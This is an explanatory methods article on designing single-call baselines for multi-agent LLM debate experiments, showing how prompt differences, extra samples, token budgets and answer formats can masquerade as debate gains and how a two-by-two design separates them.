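# Baselines for debate experiments: separating the effect of debate from the effect of the prompt

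## What is a debate experiment, and what is it compared with?

A debate experiment tests whether a language model answers questions better when several calls to it exchange arguments. Researchers run the same questions through the debate and through a simpler procedure, called the baseline, and compare the scores. The baseline is very often one plain request to the same model. That request has no other debaters, and it usually also lacks some of the debate's instructions, so either difference could explain a higher score for the debate.

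### Calls, prompts and scores

A large language model continues a text token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. A call is one request to the model and the text it returns. The model keeps nothing between calls, so for a debate agent to "remember" its earlier answer, the experimenter's program has to include that answer in the next request. An agent in this literature is usually just a series of calls with a running history, and three agents can be three copies of one model.

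A request to a model normally has two parts, a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt comes before the question and holds standing instructions, such as the model's role, its method and its output format. The user prompt holds the question and any other material for that turn. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a study of how debating agents settle on a final answer, includes examples of both. Its example system prompt contains a role with a short persona description, and its example user prompt contains the task, the input and the agent's previous response.

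Experimenters can put an instruction in the system prompt or in a separate prompt. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) gave every model the same generic one-sentence system prompt about being a helpful assistant. They put the instruction to examine the other agents' solutions in a separate prompt that only debating agents received. A single-call baseline could therefore have the same system prompt and still lack that instruction.

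Two calls with the same prompt can return different text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeated calls return nearly the same answer. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026), for example, used a temperature of 0.7 for both the ordinary debate and the independent samples, and 0 for a judge that broke ties. Three copies of one model with the same prompt at temperature 0 would have little to debate, because they would all start with nearly the same answer.

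The score is nearly always accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the known answer. Two benchmarks appear throughout this literature. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

A single call, in the strict sense, is one request that returns one answer with no later revision. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from self-consistency, which samples several answers from one fixed prompt and takes the most frequent. Majority vote is the more general term for taking the most frequent answer among independent samples, whether they come from one model or several.

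### The standard answer debate

Most later work builds on the protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). It is an answer debate, in which the models read each other's answers and revise their own to try to reach a better answer.

1. Each of *n* agents receives the question and answers it alone. This is round zero.
2. The program collects the answers and shows each agent what the others wrote, with a request for an updated answer.
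3. Step 2 repeats until the agents have revised *T* times.
4. A rule turns the last set of answers into one.

One transcript in Du and colleagues' paper shows agents solving a math problem about hotel laundry. Each room has a comforter, two sheets, twice as many pillow cases as sheets, and twice as many towels as pillow cases. The task is to find the total number of pieces in 80 rooms. The first agent counted 15 pieces per room and correctly answered 1,200. The second counted two pillow cases instead of four, got nine pieces per room and answered 720. After reading the first agent's work, it changed its answer to 1,200.

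The exchange can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In a problem about toy workers, one agent reached the correct answer, 18, in the middle of the debate, but dropped it after reading the other agent's faulty working. Both agents gave 3.6 as their final answer.

Wynn and colleagues supply a notation that keeps the two prompts apart. Write $q$ for the question, $l_i$ for the model behind agent $i$, and $g_i^t$ for the response of agent $i$ in round $t$. Round zero uses the starting prompt:

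$$g_i^0 \sim l_i\big(P_{\text{start}}(q)\big)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the response is a random draw, because of the temperature. In rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$ each agent receives the debate prompt, which contains the question, its own last response and the set $o_i^t$ of the other agents' last responses:

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\, o_i^t,\, g_i^{t-1})\big), \qquad o_i^t = \{\, g_j^{t-1} : j \neq i \,\}$$

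The final answer is the most frequent one in the last round:

$$a = \text{majority}\big(g_1^T, \dots, g_n^T\big)$$

A plain single call is $a \sim l(P_{\text{start}}(q))$. This is the same as what one agent does in round zero, provided the experimenter uses the same starting prompt for both. The single call has no equivalent of $P_{\text{debate}}$.

Papers count rounds differently, so anyone matching a baseline to a debate has to know which count the paper uses. Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1" in their figures. By that count, a two-round debate has one revision, and three agents make six calls. Wynn and colleagues count the independent answers as round zero, so three agents make nine calls in a two-round debate.

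Debates also differ in how they reach a final answer. Du and colleagues describe agents that nearly always converge on one answer, while Wynn and colleagues explicitly describe a vote. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a designated judge decides in 39.1%. Of the 97 designs that formalize a rule for resolving the debate, 46.4% use majority voting.

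Du and colleagues ran their main experiments with three agents on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a model now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the design of their comparison is still useful. They compared debate with a single call, with "reflection", in which one agent criticizes and revises its own first answer, and with a majority vote among agents that never communicate. Accuracy on one hundred problems per task was as follows.

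| Procedure | Six-number arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
| Reflection | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Debate scores far higher than every other method on arithmetic. On GSM8K it leads the single call by eight points but the vote by only four, which is about the size of the stated uncertainty. The paper reports no vote for MMLU, where debate scored 71.1 and the single call 63.9, on the ground that individual responses are hard to compare. That is a strange reason for a multiple-choice test, and Wynn and colleagues later took votes on MMLU without difficulty.

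### Judged debate serves another purpose

Five years earlier, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a different game under the same name. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent does best by persuading the judge to choose it over the other.

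The proposal's example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew nothing about passports at first and does not need to consider every argument about both places, because each debater has a motive to point out the decisive flaw in the other's choice. The proposal depends on the claim, presented as an open empirical question, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

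Debate here is meant to help the judge. Irving and colleagues wanted people to be able to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly, and they meant debate mainly as a training signal. After training, the system can give its opening answer without the argument. Their one experiment measured the judge's accuracy. Two agents competed to convince a classifier of handwritten digits that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

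*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) places debate experiments within scalable oversight, the attempt to let a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is also part of this work, and it lets the judge question the debaters. The natural baseline for a judged debate is therefore another way of informing the same judge, such as consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser argue for one assigned answer.

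Different kinds of debate experiment can include a judge, so a more reliable way to tell them apart is to ask whether the judge knows less than the debaters and whose accuracy the study reports. In the Multi-Persona system that Smit and colleagues describe, for example, an "angel" agent and a "devil" agent present answers to a judge that can stop the debate early. This resembles the game of Irving and colleagues, but it is meant to produce a better final answer, and its score is the accuracy of the whole system.

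### What changes when a debate replaces a single call

For answer debate, at least six things change together.

| | Plain single call | Answer debate, *n* agents and *T* revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Starting prompt | Starting prompt, then a debate prompt; often roles as well |
| Independent samples | 1 | *n* |
| Chances to revise | None | *T* for each agent |
| Text from other agents | None | *n* − 1 responses per agent in every revision |
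| Tokens | One prompt and one answer | *n*(*T* + 1) calls, with the others' answers to re-read |
| Choice of final answer | Nothing to choose between | A vote, a judge or an aggregating agent |

Instructions are the easiest of these to overlook, because a debate prompt looks like a routine part of the setup. Du and colleagues gave every procedure the same starting prompt, but their debate prompts contain instructions that the starting prompts do not. When the task is to name a legal chess move, the debate prompt includes an instruction to "double check" that the move is valid. For biographies, it includes an instruction to closely examine the agent's own text and the other agents' text. A model might benefit from these instructions even without other agents.

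Other designs differ more from the plain call. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives separate system prompts for a debater, a critic and an aggregator, and the critic is instructed to look for flaws, missing constraints and alternative reasoning. Du and colleagues also found that prompt wording can affect accuracy within a debate. When they told the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician but kept the rest of the procedure the same, MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1 to 74.2.

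A debate provides both extra samples and chances to revise, although the two could in principle be separated. Voting over several independent answers can help because scattered errors tend to cancel when the correct answer is the most common one. Revision could help even a lone agent if it notices a mistake on a second reading. Only the text from other agents makes the procedure a debate, and the model never receives that text without the extra samples and the chance to revise.

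Tokens grow faster than the number of calls suggests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a framework for comparing multi-agent systems with simpler ones, works out the cost. Let a prompt take $c$ tokens and an answer $\ell$, and let each agent, when it revises, read its prompt and the latest answers of the others. With rounds counted from zero, the debate uses

$$n(T+1)(c+\ell) + T\,n(n-1)\,\ell$$

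tokens. The first term is the price of the calls themselves and the second is the price of reading the other agents. With three agents, two revisions, a prompt of 200 tokens and answers of 300, the total is 8,100 tokens, against 500 for the single call: nine times the calls and about sixteen times the tokens. Measured runs show the same pattern. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a debate of three agents over three rounds generated about as many tokens as nine independent samples, but it processed 3.4 times as many in total, and the study attributes the gap to agents re-reading each other's transcripts.

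The rule that picks the answer can add another model call with its own prompt. The aggregator in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* receives two candidate answers and an instruction to select the better one, or the closer one if both are wrong. This adds a new judgement on the question that a plain single call does not include.

A mismatch in prompts can also inflate the single call's score. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to work carefully, try several approaches and verify. On a hard subset of MMLU, a Qwen model scored 66.7% this way with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. They caution that the long call used different wording from the standard prompt. Its six-point lead might come from that wording, from the absence of misleading peers or from something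 else, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

Motger and colleagues see the same problem across the field, where published scores mix the effect of debate itself with that of "unstated design choices". Even the careful comparison by Du and colleagues does not separate these effects. In their arithmetic test, debate scored 14.8 points higher than a single call. The starting prompts were identical, so the wording of round zero cannot explain the gain. But the debate prompt could explain some of it, and so could the extra samples, the second look, the other agents' reasoning, the added computation or the way the final answer was reached.

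## How can a prompt produce a gain that looks like a debate gain?

Suppose an experimenter asks a model, "Pens come in packs of 12 for 9 dollars. How much do 60 pens cost?" In the single-call baseline, the model gets only that question. Each debating agent also gets a paragraph that assigns it a role and explains how to work and how to write down the answer. If the debate scores higher over a few hundred such questions, the paragraph may be the reason, because most of it could have helped a single model too.

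Such a paragraph can add a role, a method, a missing task requirement, worked examples or a stricter output format. The pen question and its sample instructions are fictional, but the results come from published experiments.

### What a longer prompt can add

An experimenter who wants the agents to differ might open one agent's system prompt with "You are an accountant who checks supplier invoices for mistakes." This makes that agent different from the others, but it also changes the text that the model continues, and so the probabilities of its answers. *Principled Personas* (2025) notes that earlier work added expert personas for reasoning, coding and question answering, often on the unstated belief that they make the model more competent. The paper tests this belief by subtracting the score with no persona from the score with an expert persona. At minimum, it expects the difference not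 to be negative. Measuring the difference takes only two single calls per question, with no debate. But when only the debating agents have personas, the difference becomes part of the debate's score.

Bertalanič and Fortuna write in *The Cost of Consensus* that when a team of agents with different personas becomes more accurate, the effect of the communication is "difficult to decouple" from the effect of the system prompts. They left personas out of their own debates for this reason.

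A prompt can help more directly by giving the model a method, such as "Work out the number of packs first, then the price, and check each step." Any working that a model writes first can influence the answer that follows. Smit and colleagues list one prompt with an instruction to think step by step before giving a letter, and another that ends with "The Answer to the question is:", which leaves no room for working. If a debate used the first prompt and the single call used the second, the comparison would partly measure whether the model reasons before it answers. The size of this effect depends on the task. Among Smit and colleagues' single-agent configurations, which differ mainly in the prompt, the best scored 0.27 on a chess task and the median 0.18. On the medical benchmark MedQA, the best and the median were only one point apart.

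Asking a model to check its answer can also lower its score. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tried three wordings of a request to review an earlier answer. On 200 GSM8K problems, all three lowered Llama-2's score, from 62.0 before review to between 43.5 and 58.0 after one round. Each wording used the same number of calls, so the 14.5-point difference between the best and worst came from the wording alone.

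### A requirement that arrives late

A later prompt can also complete the description of the task. Suppose the task is to find the total price of the pens, but only the second-round prompt includes the instruction "Give the total in cents." If the answer key contains 4,500, an agent that answered 45 in round zero will become correct in round one by converting its answer to cents. Accuracy will rise steeply, but the agents may have learned nothing from each other.

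Huang and colleagues found this fault in a published test of self-correction, in which one model criticizes and rewrites its own output. Madaan and colleagues gave a model 20 to 30 words, or "concepts", and scored its text by concept coverage, the share of those words that it used. They included example sentences in their first prompt but did not clearly tell the model to use every word. In the feedback prompt, they then asked the model which words were missing.

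In one example, the list had 30 words, and the model's first attempt, a single sentence about a toddler on an icy deck, used 16 of them. It left out "priest", "piano" and "cupcake", among others. Huang and colleagues moved the requirement to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that includes "ALL" of the concepts. They tested both prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a model from 2023.

| First prompt | Coverage, one call | Coverage after correction, seven calls | Change |
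|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues published it | 44.0 | 67.0 | +23.0 |
| Original, in the rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| With the full requirement | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

One call with the fuller prompt scored 14.8 points higher than the published seven-call procedure, and correcting that call's output lowered its coverage. Correction had appeared to help only because the original first prompt was incomplete.

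The fuller prompt also asks for a paragraph, while the examples in the original were single sentences. A longer text has more room for the words on the list, so some of the rise from 53.0 to 81.8 may come from length. Any gain from length is still a prompt effect, because both prompts were run with one call.

This experiment involved no debate and used an old model. Performance on its task is also unusually easy to improve with one line of instruction, since a short sentence can state the whole scoring rule. Few math problems have a hidden requirement like this, so an effect of nearly 29 points would be surprising on GSM8K. But answer debates can also pair a short first prompt with more detailed instructions in later rounds, as in the chess debates of Du and colleagues. Huang and colleagues recommend putting the complete task description in the first prompt and spending equal effort on the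 prompts for both stages.

### Demonstrations and output formats

A demonstration is a solved example placed before the question, such as "Eggs come in boxes of 6 for 2 dollars. How much do 18 eggs cost? 18 ÷ 6 = 3 boxes, and 3 × 2 = 6. Answer: 6." It can convey the method, level of detail and format. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested demonstrations with ChatGPT-3.5. On 100 GSM8K problems, a single agent scored 69 without a demonstration and 83 with one.

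They also varied the description of the task on FOLIO-wiki, a logic benchmark where the model must mark a statement as true, false or unknown. Without a detailed description, agents often confused "false" with "unknown". Adding one raised the single agent's score from 70.22 to 73.26. The missing description is a milder version of the problem in the word-list task, where the prompt left out a requirement.

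The remaining kind of instruction affects whether a program can read the answer: "On the last line, write 'Answer:' followed by a number and nothing else." Without it, the model might finish with "forty-five dollars", and a program that searches for digits would count a correct answer as wrong. Let $r$ be the share of answers that the program can read and $c$ the share of those that are correct. If the program marks every unreadable answer wrong, the measured accuracy is

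$$A = r \times c$$

Suppose $c$ is 80% and 90% of answers are readable, so the measured accuracy is 72%. If a stricter format makes 98% of answers readable, the measured accuracy rises by 6.4 points to 78.4%, although the reasoning is no better.

Format failures have changed the result of a real debate experiment by more than this. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna required each agent to give its reasoning before a labelled final answer. With a limit of 350 tokens, the Ministral model often ran out of tokens before it reached the answer, and by the last round of debate 82.2% of its answers on a hard subset of MMLU were unreadable. Debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed the unreadable answers and reduced the gap to 3.3 points. The failures made debate look worse in this experiment, but they would make it look better if the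 single call had the looser format or the tighter limit.

### Four scores instead of two

An experimenter can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the debate by testing both the plain prompt and the debate prompt with a single call and with a debate, which gives four scores. In the debate with the plain prompt, agents still see each other's answers and update their own, but they receive no roles, methods or other added instructions.

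Write $Y_{pd}$ for the accuracy in each condition. The first index is 0 for the plain prompt and 1 for the debate prompt. The second is 0 for a single call and 1 for a debate. The following scores are invented:

| | Single call | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | $Y_{00} = 70$ | $Y_{01} = 75$ |
| Debate prompt | $Y_{10} = 76$ | $Y_{11} = 78$ |

The prompt effect is the change in score when the prompt changes and the procedure stays the same. It has one value for single calls and another for debates:

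$$P_0 = Y_{10} - Y_{00} = 76 - 70 = 6$$

$$P_1 = Y_{11} - Y_{01} = 78 - 75 = 3$$

The process effect is the change in score when a debate replaces a single call and the prompt stays the same. It also has two values, one for each prompt:

$$D_0 = Y_{01} - Y_{00} = 75 - 70 = 5$$

$$D_1 = Y_{11} - Y_{10} = 78 - 76 = 2$$

The interaction is the difference between the two process effects. The difference between the two prompt effects gives the same number:

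$$I = D_1 - D_0 = P_1 - P_0 = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = -3$$

The debate prompt alone adds 6 points and debate alone adds 5, but together they add 8 instead of the 11 they would add if the interaction were zero. The interaction is negative, which means that debate adds fewer points with the debate prompt than without it. This could happen if the instruction to check each step leads an agent to correct some of the same mistakes that another agent would have pointed out.

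The total gain is $Y_{11} - Y_{00} = 8$, and there are several correct ways to divide it:

$$8 = P_0 + D_1 = 6 + 2$$

$$8 = D_0 + P_1 = 5 + 3$$

$$8 = P_0 + D_0 + I = 6 + 5 - 3$$

When the interaction is not zero, the gain from debate depends on which prompt is used. Debate adds 2 points for someone who already uses the better prompt and 5 for someone who uses the plain one. The 2-point figure is usually more useful, because anyone who can write the debate prompt can normally give most of it to a single call.

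### Why two arms are not enough

The usual experiment measures only $Y_{00}$ and $Y_{11}$. It would report scores of 70 and 78 and a gain of 8. Many different pairs of missing scores fit that result, including these invented ones:

| Single call, debate prompt | Debate, plain prompt | Process effect, debate prompt | Process effect, plain prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 75 | +2 | +5 | −3 |
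| 78 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 78 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| 82 | 76 | −4 | +6 | −10 |

In the second row, the prompt produces the whole gain and debate adds nothing. In the last row, debate lowers the score of a model that already has the better prompt, yet the published gain is still 8. Testing more questions would make the 70 and the 78 more precise, but the experimenter would have to run the conditions left out of the experiment to find out which row is true.

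A third arm, the prompt-matched single call, gives $Y_{10}$. That is enough to calculate $P_0$ and $D_1$, and $D_1$ shows whether debate adds anything when the prompt is the same. Calculating the interaction also requires running the debate with the plain prompt. The next section covers how to rewrite a debate prompt for a model with no opponents.

Two of the experiments above contain all four scores. Wang and colleagues ran a single agent and a three-agent debate, each with and without a demonstration. Averaged over three benchmarks, the single agent scored 67.41 without the demonstration and 75.63 with it, while the debate scored 71.67 without it and 73.88 with it. The rerun by Huang and colleagues has the same structure, with self-correction in place of debate. The differences below come from subtracting the published scores.

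| | Total gain | Prompt effect, single call | Process effect, plain prompt | Process effect, fuller prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Wang and colleagues, demonstration | 6.47 | 8.22 | 4.26 | −1.75 | −6.01 |
| Huang and colleagues, full requirement | 22.1 | 28.8 | 8.1 | −6.7 | −14.8 |

If Wang and colleagues had compared only a plain single call and a debate with a demonstration, they would have found a gain of about six and a half points. When both had the demonstration, the debate scored slightly lower than the single call. The difference is larger in the study by Huang and colleagues, where correction would have appeared to add 22.1 points but actually subtracted 6.7.

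The figures from Wang and colleagues are imprecise, however, because the study used only 100 questions from each of two benchmarks and 460 from the third. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the −1.75-point difference is about three points, so it is weak evidence that debate did harm. Still, debate's lead of about four points without a demonstration did not reappear when both arms had one.

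Interactions are harder still to measure, because they combine the errors of four scores. For scores with accuracy near $a$ on $N$ questions, and with independent errors, the standard error of the interaction is approximately

$$2\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

With accuracy near 75%, an experiment would need about 3,300 questions for an interaction of −3 to be twice its standard error. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces that number, since a hard question tends to be hard in every condition. Most debate experiments are much smaller. A study with a few hundred questions may detect a large prompt effect, but it will rarely estimate the interaction precisely.

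The interaction can also be positive. On FOLIO-wiki, the detailed task description raised the single agent's score by 3.04 points and the three-agent debate's by 5.65, an interaction of 2.61 points. But when the prompt also described the answer format, the debate's score fell from 75.65 to 70.22, while the single agent's rose slightly. With only 460 questions, these differences may be partly noise.

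### The prompt also changes one debate relative to another

Changing the prompt in a debate can change accuracy enough to reverse a ranking of methods. Smit and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 by adding one sentence to the prompt, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varying X from 0 to 100. They used three existing debate systems and 376 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy improved by about 15% for Multi-Persona and about 5% for Du and colleagues' system, and hardly changed for ChatEval.

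Multi-Persona had the most room to improve because its standard prompt makes one agent, the "devil", disagree with the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, its final answers were less accurate than the first agent's opening answers, which Smit and colleagues attribute to the devil contradicting correct answers. With agreement set at 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst system on the full MedQA benchmark to the best, ahead of the methods without debate. Some of this improvement may come from the devil contradicting fewer correct answers.

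One weakness of that ranking is that Smit and colleagues chose the agreement level on 376 questions they describe as a subset of MedQA, so the final comparison included questions they had already used to choose the level. The best level also varied by task, with more agreement helping on two medical benchmarks and less agreement working better on CIAR, a set of 50 arithmetic questions with misleading intuitive answers. The chosen setting carried over well from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B.

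An instruction to agree with other agents has no meaning in a single call, so it does not fit neatly into the two-by-two design and is better treated as part of the debate procedure. The comparison can still be unfair if the experimenter tries many versions of the debate prompt and only one of the baseline. Suppose ten debate prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the experimenter tests each on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score nearly seven points above 75% by luck alone. Choosing the prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores on another removes this advantage.

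### When the two arms use different models

The arms can differ in more than their prompts. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared a debate panel with a single call on groundedness verification, the task of deciding whether a supplied text supports a claim. The panel had three agents, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat. Each agent gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then revise. A fixed rule combined the results. The single call used GPT-5 mini. Across six benchmarks with 1,950 examples in total, the panel's accuracy differed from the single call's as follows.

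| Benchmark | Difference, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | +8.5 | +4.5 to +12.4 |
| Composed | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
| RAGTruth | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| HaluEval | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 |
| WiCE | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| SciFact | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 |

VitaminC contains Wikipedia claims with subtle factual edits, and SciFact contains scientific claims. The intervals for both datasets exclude zero, so the two systems seem to differ on them, in opposite directions. But Ji states that these are differences between whole systems, not effects of debate alone. The systems differ in their model, roles, number of samples, chance to revise and rule for the final answer.

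The largest result, on VitaminC, reversed when a different model made the single call. The panel's score minus the single call's went from +8.5 to −1.3. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the published scores are not quite consistent. The new model scored 90.9% and the panel scored 85.3% in the main comparison, which would make the difference −5.6. The panel is behind by either figure. Ji says the missing control is a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge with identical prompts, decoding settings and evidence.

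The same study also measured a prompt effect while keeping the model, the data and the combining rule fixed. Ji used an automated search to rewrite the agents' personas and tested seven alternatives on 120 new examples. The original panel scored 53.33%. The alternatives scored between 2.50 points lower and 5.83 points higher, and the best one gained 5.00 points in a replication. Ji calls the result exploratory. The 5.83-point gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested, and repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points.

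The best rewrite of the prompt added instructions to accept valid paraphrases and to mark a claim as unsupported, instead of abstaining, when evidence was missing. The scoring rule counted every abstention as an error. The new prompt corrected seven answers, all cases where the original panel had abstained, and made no correct answers wrong. The agents had clearer instructions about when to commit to an answer, but no new evidence or additional round of debate. An experimenter could give the same instructions to a single judge.

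## How is a single-call baseline with the same system prompt built?

A prompt-matched single call receives the same system prompt as the debating agents and answers the question once, without seeing another agent's answer. Building this baseline mostly means copying the prompt, but it takes judgement when the prompt mentions other agents, gives each agent a different role or adds instructions after the first answers.

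### The procedure in order

1. Fix the model version, the temperature, the maximum length of a response, the tools and any supplied documents, and use the same settings in both arms. A dated model name such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 is safer than a general one, because a provider can redirect a general name to a newer model halfway through an experiment.
2. Choose one program or grader to read the final answers, and decide beforehand how it will treat answers it cannot read.
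3. Copy the debating agents' system prompt word for word, and use the user prompt from round zero.
4. Remove only the words that cannot apply without other agents, and log each removal with a reason.
5. Run both arms on the same questions with several seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, so a new seed usually gives a fresh set of answers. If a provider offers no seed, repeated runs do the same job.

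If the single call runs at temperature 0 to give steadier scores and the debate runs at 0.7 so that the agents differ, the two arms differ in decoding as well as in debate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance and recommends drawing several answers to each question instead.

Equal limits on length can still leave the arms with very different amounts of reasoning. Some models reason before they answer, and the experimenter can set a budget for that reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave a single call and a debate the same total budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the visible reasoning averaged 248 words for the single call and 654 for the debate. According to Google's documentation,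 the budget is a guide, not a hard cap, so an experimenter should record both the length requested and the length used.

Tran and Kiela also graded both arms with the same model and the same rubric, under which a response passes if it contains the correct answer. A response that names two candidate answers might therefore pass, which could favour a debate that ends in a long summary. Grading only the final answer in each response avoids this.

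In that study, the budget and the grader matched, but the prompts differed. The single call's system prompt asks the model to be "as succinct as possible", while the debaters' prompt asks for "the best possible answer". The difference may not matter, but the experiment cannot rule out that it does.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) comes closer to the full procedure. Three agents made numerical forecasts about 20 economic events. The study kept the models, prompts, base temperature and events the same across three forms of debate and a condition in which the agents never saw each other's messages. It measured agreement and variety of argument, so it cannot show whether debate makes answers more accurate. The no-interaction condition also has two rounds, so it uses more than a single call.

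### A debate prompt beside its single-call version

The prompt below is fictional. One of three debating agents receives the text on the left before it sees the question.

| Debate system prompt | Single-call version | Log |
|---|---|---|
| You are an accountant who checks supplier invoices for mistakes. | You are an accountant who checks supplier invoices for mistakes. | Kept |
| Two other agents are working on the same problem. | | Removed: there are no other agents |
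| Work out the answer step by step and check each calculation. | Work out the answer step by step and check each calculation. | Kept |
| When you see the other agents' solutions, look for missing conditions and arithmetic mistakes. | Look for missing conditions and arithmetic mistakes. | Opening clause removed: there are no other solutions |
| Change your answer only if you find a mistake in it. | Change your answer only if you find a mistake in it. | Kept: a model can correct a draft within one response |
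| On the last line, write "Answer:" followed by a number and nothing else. | On the last line, write "Answer:" followed by a number and nothing else. | Kept |

The instruction about missing conditions is the hardest to convert. Deleting the whole sentence would remove a check that a model can do alone, and the effect of that check would be wrongly attributed to debate. Shortening the sentence keeps the check, but the model is then told to examine its own work instead of someone else's. The experimenter should record this change in the log and, if another run is feasible, can test the baseline with and without the sentence.

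Some debate wording has no single-call equivalent. Du and colleagues tried two ways of asking agents to update their answers. One asked for a new response "based off the opinion of other agents", and the other told agents to use those opinions "as additional advice". With the "additional advice" wording, agents took longer to agree and their final consensus was more often correct. Neither phrase applies to a model working alone, so any effect of choosing one over the other is an effect of the debate procedure.

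An experimenter could also leave the system prompt unchanged, including its references to absent agents, but removing those references is usually better. Although the unchanged prompt is the most literal match, a model might invent the missing opponents or hold back part of its answer until they reply.

### When the agents have different roles

If the debating agents have different roles, such as accountant, shopkeeper and teacher, there is no single system prompt to copy into the baseline. An experimenter has three reasonable options.

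| Baseline | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One call per role, with the scores averaged | Whether debate improves on a typical member of the panel | No call has all the instructions |
| One call that receives all the roles | Whether one model with all the advice can match the panel | Roles may conflict, and the prompt is longer than any agent's |
| One call that stages the debate itself | Whether the debate needs separate calls | The response contains a simulated debate |

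One call per role should normally be the main baseline, because it leaves every agent's prompt almost unchanged. Suppose the accountant scores 74 alone, the shopkeeper 68 and the teacher 77, for an average of 73. If the debate scores 78, it beats the average by five points but the teacher by only one. Both comparisons are useful, so the experimenter should publish each role's score. If the best role is used as a baseline, it should be chosen on a separate set of questions. If two agents share a role, that role should count twice in the average.

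Some roles cannot work alone. For example, the critic in Tran and Kiela's debate has to find flaws in an opponent's answer and then give an improved one. A small deletion would not turn its system prompt into a prompt for answering a question alone. The role is part of the debate procedure, so the experimenter should leave it out of the average and report the omission.

Putting the instructions for all the roles in one call keeps their useful knowledge together. This works well when the roles amount to a list of things to check, such as prices, units and hidden conditions, but badly when one role must defend an answer and another must attack it, because the model has to follow one instruction over the other.

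Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, ran the entire debate in a single call. Their prompt told the model to choose several "entities", run three rounds of argument between them and take a vote, and it included one or two worked examples. They compared this with a single call that had one worked example of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They tested on two types of logic puzzle, 200 of each, in which the model fills in a grid from clues.

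On the grid puzzles, simulating five entities raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 28.9% to 37.0% and lowered GPT-4o mini's from 18.5% to 14%. GPT-4o's share of correctly filled cells rose from 36.0% to 49.0%, but its share of blank outputs also fell, from 22.3% to 0.8%. If blank grids score zero and are of average size, GPT-4o's accuracy on the non-blank grids would have risen only from about 46% to 49%, and most of the 13-point gain would come from leaving fewer grids blank.

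These three models are now old, and the comparison changed the examples and the instructions together. The method is still useful as a control. If a debate staged within a single response performs as well as a real one, the separate calls are probably unnecessary. But the staged debate can't serve as a no-debate baseline, because the arguments inside the response might help in the same way as arguments from other agents.

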